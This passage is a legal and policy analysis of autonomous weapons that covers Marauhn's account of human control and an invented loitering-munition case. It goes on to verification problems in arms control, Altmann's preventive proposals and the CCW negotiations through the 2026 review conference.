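Marauhn was probably the speaker who rejected meaningful human control as a legal standard at the 2015 conference. Singer and Neugebauer name no speaker, but they pair the rejection with the claim that existing law has sufficient rules even for situations separated in time and place, as when a weapon strikes long after its release and far away. The next heading is also about time and place. The rejection comes from the fifth panel, which also dealt with the technical enhancement of soldiers, and in the book Marauhn's chapter directly follows the one on that subject. This evidence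 isn't proof, because the same panel also discussed criminal law and attribution.

Marauhn's chapter names cognition (predictability) and volition (intent) as elements of human control. They resemble the knowledge and intent that criminal law requires. If control consists of these two elements, courts can examine it with existing concepts, and a separate standard may add little. This approach is harder to apply to weapons that nobody can predict. Singer and Neugebauer report an argument from the fifth panel that a machine's unpredictable behaviour escapes any legal assessment that presupposes human action. One suggested remedy was a ban on systems too unpredictable to guarantee lawful behaviour, similar to the ban on self-teaching systems raised in another panel.

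Conference participants disagreed more sharply about value-based decisions. Some wanted to prohibit autonomous weapons because a machine can't refuse an order, and they saw refusal as a last safeguard of humanity in war. Others replied that the law already contains most of the relevant ethics, so a machine only has to obey it. This reply is less convincing where the law merely permits an attack. For example, a soldier may lawfully shoot an enemy bathing in a river, but may also decide not to.

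The chapter's last heading proposes applying the law in context. This has an advantage over a uniform standard because releasing the same weapon can be lawful in one place and reckless in another. But it leaves the first judgement to the commander and the state that want to use the weapon. Amoroso and Tamburrini want a legal instrument that fixes the human's role beforehand, which would give a commander less room to argue that the circumstances were special.

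### A radar beside a clinic

An invented example shows where these positions differ. At 10:00 a commander releases a loitering munition against enemy radars. Reconnaissance from that morning shows one radar on a hill, three kilometres from the nearest village. The munition can search the area for two hours and nobody can recall it. At 10:45 the enemy crew parks the radar beside a clinic in the village. When the crew switches the radar on at 11:30, the munition dives and destroys it, killing nine patients.

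Nothing malfunctioned, and the radar was a military objective throughout. The enemy should have kept it away from the clinic as far as feasible, but the attacker still had its own duties. The legal dispute is about proportionality and precautions.

When the commander released the munition, he intended to destroy a radar and did not want to harm patients. He knew where the radar was at that moment, how long the munition could fly and that he couldn't stop it. He probably also knew that crews move their radars to survive, and he could have seen on a map that the village was inside the search area.

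If Marauhn is right about the launch, the inquiry begins with these facts. If the commander could feasibly have drawn a smaller search area or set a shorter flight time, he failed to take a required precaution and his state is responsible. A war crime is much harder to prove, because he knew only that the attack might kill patients, not that it would. A court that accepted recklessness as sufficient might still convict him. If the munition had searched only empty desert and the enemy had secretly set up a clinic there, the same inquiry would probably find an accident.

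Akerson would object that nobody weighed the patients' lives against the value of the radar at 11:30, when the munition struck. That is true, whatever an inquiry into the launch finds. If the commander escaped conviction, Human Rights Watch would see an example of the accountability gap. Under Geiss's risk-management duties, the state would be responsible for letting a weapon that it could not recall search near a village for two hours, and under strict liability it would pay the families without proof of fault. Amoroso and Tamburrini would find the human control insufficient because no one could stop the strike when it went wrong.

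Much of the disagreement depends on what counts as an attack. If the attack is the weapon's release, the commander judged its legality, well or badly. But if each dive is a separate attack, nobody made the case-by-case judgement that Nash demands for this one. The difference would hardly matter if the weapon flew for only five minutes, because the commander's knowledge of the village would still be current. After a flight of several days, he would have to answer for what happened in a village he knew almost nothing about.

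## What arms control could add

The commander in the radar example already had his munition. An arms control treaty would apply earlier, when a state decides whether to develop or buy such a weapon. Marauhn has worked on arms control since his doctoral thesis, and in a February 2022 interview he explained what he expects of it.

### Marauhn's case for adapting old treaties

The Asser Institute (2022) published the interview four days after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Marauhn argues that many decision-makers naively trusted in peace after the Cold War and gave up arms control agreements. His example is the 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE Treaty), which gave NATO and the Warsaw Pact equal limits on tanks, aircraft and other heavy equipment. He thinks an adapted version would have eased the tension between Russia and Ukraine. This is hard to prove, because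 a government that has decided on war can leave a treaty first, and Russia had already suspended its participation in the CFE Treaty in 2007.

Marauhn says lawyers can "provide the instruments that politicians can use" to solve the problem of arms control, but can't solve it themselves. They also need help from engineers and social scientists to understand new weapons.

Marauhn says very little about autonomous weapons. He lists them with cyber weapons and 3D-printed weapons as developments the law must adapt to. He doesn't propose banning or limiting them, and he doesn't discuss artificial intelligence or how anyone could verify a rule on autonomy. He argues that arms control law has developed only after catastrophes, and that because nobody can stop new technologies from emerging, lawyers should think about managing risks as well as about prohibitions. His claim about catastrophes is too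 sweeping, since states banned blinding lasers before any catastrophe, but his wish to act sooner fits autonomous weapons well.

Marauhn would also keep the old treaties and add to them, because he considers renegotiating them complex and unpromising. His model is the agreement that rewrote the deep-seabed chapter of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea without formally amending it. A new CCW protocol would likewise build on an existing treaty, though he does not draw that comparison.

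The plans for his Amsterdam chair focused on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. According to the Asser Institute's announcement (2021), he was to monitor compliance with existing treaties and review whether current approaches still work, including for new technologies. Artificial intelligence comes up in the announcement only in a remark by the institute's director, Janne Nijman, who hoped he would exchange ideas on military AI with the institute's researchers.

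### The parts of an arms control rule

Politicians can use an arms control instrument only if it specifies what it covers, what states must do, how others can check compliance, and what happens after a breach. The Chemical Weapons Convention specifies all four. Marauhn counts the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the convention, among arms control's best achievements.

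Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's broad definition, any toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless a state holds it for a permitted purpose, such as industry or medicine, in a type and quantity that fit the purpose. The convention therefore lets a water company keep chlorine but bans an army from putting it in shells. Autonomous weapons are harder to define. A broad definition covers the Harpy and other weapons that armies have used for decades, while states could evade a narrow one, for example by adding a button that the operator always presses.

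States could ban possession of lethal autonomous weapons, or ban only certain uses, such as attacks on people or attacks in towns. A looser transparency obligation would only require them to report how many such weapons they have and how they reviewed them. This would not stop anyone from buying the weapons, but it would make it harder to introduce autonomy unnoticed through upgrades, which was Stroh's worry.

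Inspectors verify the declarations that the convention requires by counting munitions, taking samples and comparing a plant's records with its output. This works fairly well because a militarily useful stock of poison takes up space and needs tonnes of raw material.

The response to breaches is the weakest part of arms control, even for chemical weapons. After OPCW investigators found that the Syrian air force had used chemical weapons, the member states suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021. That was a mild penalty, but harsher measures would have needed approval from the UN Security Council, where Russia has a veto.

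### Why software is hard to inspect

Suppose an inspector examines two drones with the same camera, missile and radio link. One fires only when an operator presses a button, while the other can fire by itself. Measuring and weighing them won't reveal this difference, because it lies in the program. Reading the code would show her only what was installed that day, and the crew could load another version after she left. Counting doesn't help either, since one copy of the program can equip a whole fleet.

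In his half of the Deutsche Stiftung Friedensforschung paper, Altmann ruled out verification in advance because he expected all armed forces to refuse inspectors access to their software. He proposed checking afterwards, using the large amounts of sensor and communications data that remote control produces. If other states suspected a violation, the accused state would have to give this data to a neutral body, such as the International Committee of the Red Cross, which would determine whether a human had made each decision to attack. Altmann had worked on the idea with the physicist Mark Gubrud.

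The proposal requires proof that a person ordered a particular attack. That is difficult, but proving that a drone is incapable of attacking alone is impossible. A state could forge the data, but depositing a cryptographic fingerprint of each record, a short code that no longer matches if anyone alters the file, would make later forgery much harder. The fingerprint wouldn't show whether the operator had time to think before ordering the attack. The check begins only after somebody has fired, so it resembles an inquiry by Marauhn's fact-finding commission more than an inspection of a chemical plant.

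### Altmann's preventive arms control

Altmann's first choice was much broader than a ban on autonomy. He wanted to prohibit all armed unmanned vehicles, except for types already widespread in 2000, such as cruise missiles and torpedoes, and automatic defences against aircraft and attacks on ships. Inspectors could check this rule by looking for bomb bays and weapon mounts. By his account only the United States, Israel, Britain and Iran would have had to give up systems already in service. He did not expect them to agree, so he offered a fallback:

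- bans on vehicles that decide on attacks autonomously, on new kinds of unmanned nuclear carriers and on space weapons;
- limits on the number, range, payload and endurance of remotely controlled armed vehicles;
- an almost complete ban on vehicles smaller than 20 to 50 centimetres, even unarmed civilian ones, with exceptions for tasks like searching collapsed buildings;
- wider export controls, and regular exchanges of information about armed unmanned vehicles in regions beyond Europe.

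A ban on all armed drones is easy to inspect but requires a great deal of states. Inspectors can't check beforehand whether states are complying with the less demanding ban on autonomous attack.

Altmann's main reason for acting early was stability. He imagined two fleets of unmanned combat aircraft watching each other across a border during a crisis, programmed to react automatically because a few seconds' delay could mean destruction. If one side misread an ambiguous event as an attack, the systems could start a war that neither government wanted. Humanitarian law offers little protection here, since every shot might be aimed at a lawful military target. He also thought the military advantages of autonomy were so strong that general legal principles could not prevent its adoption and only an explicit ban could.

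At the same event, Marauhn stressed the limits set by existing law. He argued that decision-makers must rule out unlawful options before weighing the rest, which requires knowing the current law. Existing law is a practical place to start because customary law binds even states that would never sign Altmann's treaty. However, in his last thesis he called the legal framework for armed drones outside armed conflict deficient. He also considered special rules for the grey area between police and military operations.

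The two papers mostly address different questions, but they do disagree about whether the technology itself matters. Germany's defence minister had argued that drones were as ethically neutral as crewed aircraft, and Altmann objected that some weapons make war more likely. In 2022 Marauhn said that whether a technology is good or bad depends on the human factor, not the technology, which is closer to the minister's view. Altmann has the better argument where speed is the danger, because two cautious governments can still own systems that react too fast for either of them to intervene.

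Much of Altmann's programme is now out of date. He expected armed unmanned vehicles in many countries within ten to twenty years, and Russia and Ukraine now use them in very large numbers, including hobby drones about the size he wanted to ban. He hoped to build on the CFE Treaty because its limits on combat aircraft apply with or without a pilot, but the treaty lost its main purpose when Russia left in 2023. Diplomats are still discussing one part of his list, the ban on autonomous attack.

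### The Geneva draft

In 2024 the Group of Governmental Experts began drafting what its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, called a "rolling text", a set of elements for a possible agreement. The group left open whether the agreement would be binding. The version of 18 December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), defines an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. Read literally, this definition covers the Harpy. The definition therefore bans nothing by itself, and the prohibitions have to separate acceptable weapons from unacceptable ones.

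Much of the draft restates existing law. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* says a November 2024 version included the applicability of humanitarian law and the duty to ensure human responsibility. The group had already recorded in 2019 that states must not use an autonomous weapon that is inherently indiscriminate or causes unnecessary suffering, prohibitions that apply to every weapon.

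The ban on using autonomous weapons without "context-appropriate" human control and judgement goes further. A binding protocol would settle whether states have such a duty, but they would still argue about what it means. According to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025), delegates were still debating the phrase in September 2025.

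Limits on targets, duration and area may not be entirely new, because the duty to take precautions may already require them. The group's 2023 report said states should restrict all three. In the radar example, a fixed limit would mean a court didn't have to work out which precautions were feasible that morning.

Box IV, a chapter of the draft, contained measures that states would take "in addition to their legal obligations". In March 2026, Stop Killer Robots asked for those words to be deleted because it wanted the measures themselves to become obligations (*Box IV*, 2026). If the words stayed, a government could treat the whole chapter as good practice.

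Digital Watch's list includes no declarations of stocks or inspections, and the prohibitions cover use rather than possession. The draft had a definition and obligations but, unlike the Chemical Weapons Convention, no verification system. It was closer to an addition to humanitarian law than to arms control as Altmann understood it.

The group finished its work in September 2026. A month earlier, the ICRC (2026) had praised the definition in the July draft as "workable and principled" and warned against weakening it. Geo News reported in *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) that nearly 130 countries then agreed on a text that defines autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch, in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), regretted that the final report left out some of the progress made but considered it a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.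 In *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), Automated Decision Research counted more than 70 states that supported using the group's work as a basis for treaty negotiations, up from 42 a year before.

### The review conference and the General Assembly

The decision fell to the CCW's review conference in Geneva, which began on 16 November 2026. Løvold (2026) reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian diplomat, had proposed fifteen days of negotiations in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028.

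*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), a detailed account by a writer who openly favours a treaty, describes how the plan failed after a clear majority had backed it early in the week. By Thursday evening, delegates had put the main parts of the proposal in square brackets, which mark wording still in dispute. Under one disputed sentence, the new agreement would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law and add new rules only "where necessary". At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the text still provided for states to negotiate an instrument, and for that instrument to include prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both parts, and by half past three they were gone. The states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

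The drafting will continue until 2028, and the expert group is to recommend whether the result should be binding, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). The Lausanne law professor Ziegler notes in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026) that the conference gave no specific mandate to negotiate a binding agreement. Since the group must still decide by consensus, Russia or the United States can block such an agreement in 2028 too.

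Marauhn's 2022 recommendation to add to an existing treaty is harder to carry out when that treaty gives every party a veto. The seabed agreement he cited as a model did not face this obstacle because the UN General Assembly adopted it by a vote in 1994.

The General Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023, by 152 votes to 4. Another resolution a year later led to two days of consultations in New York in May 2025. Løvold reports that 163 countries voted for a further resolution on 29 October 2026. These resolutions aren't binding, but they show that many countries would support a treaty negotiated outside the CCW.

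States took that route with anti-personnel mines. The Ottawa Convention of 1997, which Marauhn mentions as a success of civil society, bans them completely and has more than 150 parties. The United States, Russia and China never joined. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, all neighbours of Russia, announced their withdrawal in 2025 because they wanted the option of using mines against a Russian invasion. A treaty on autonomous weapons without the major military powers would face the same pressure, and probably more, because a state that kept the rules could not easily tell whether its neighbour's drones complied.
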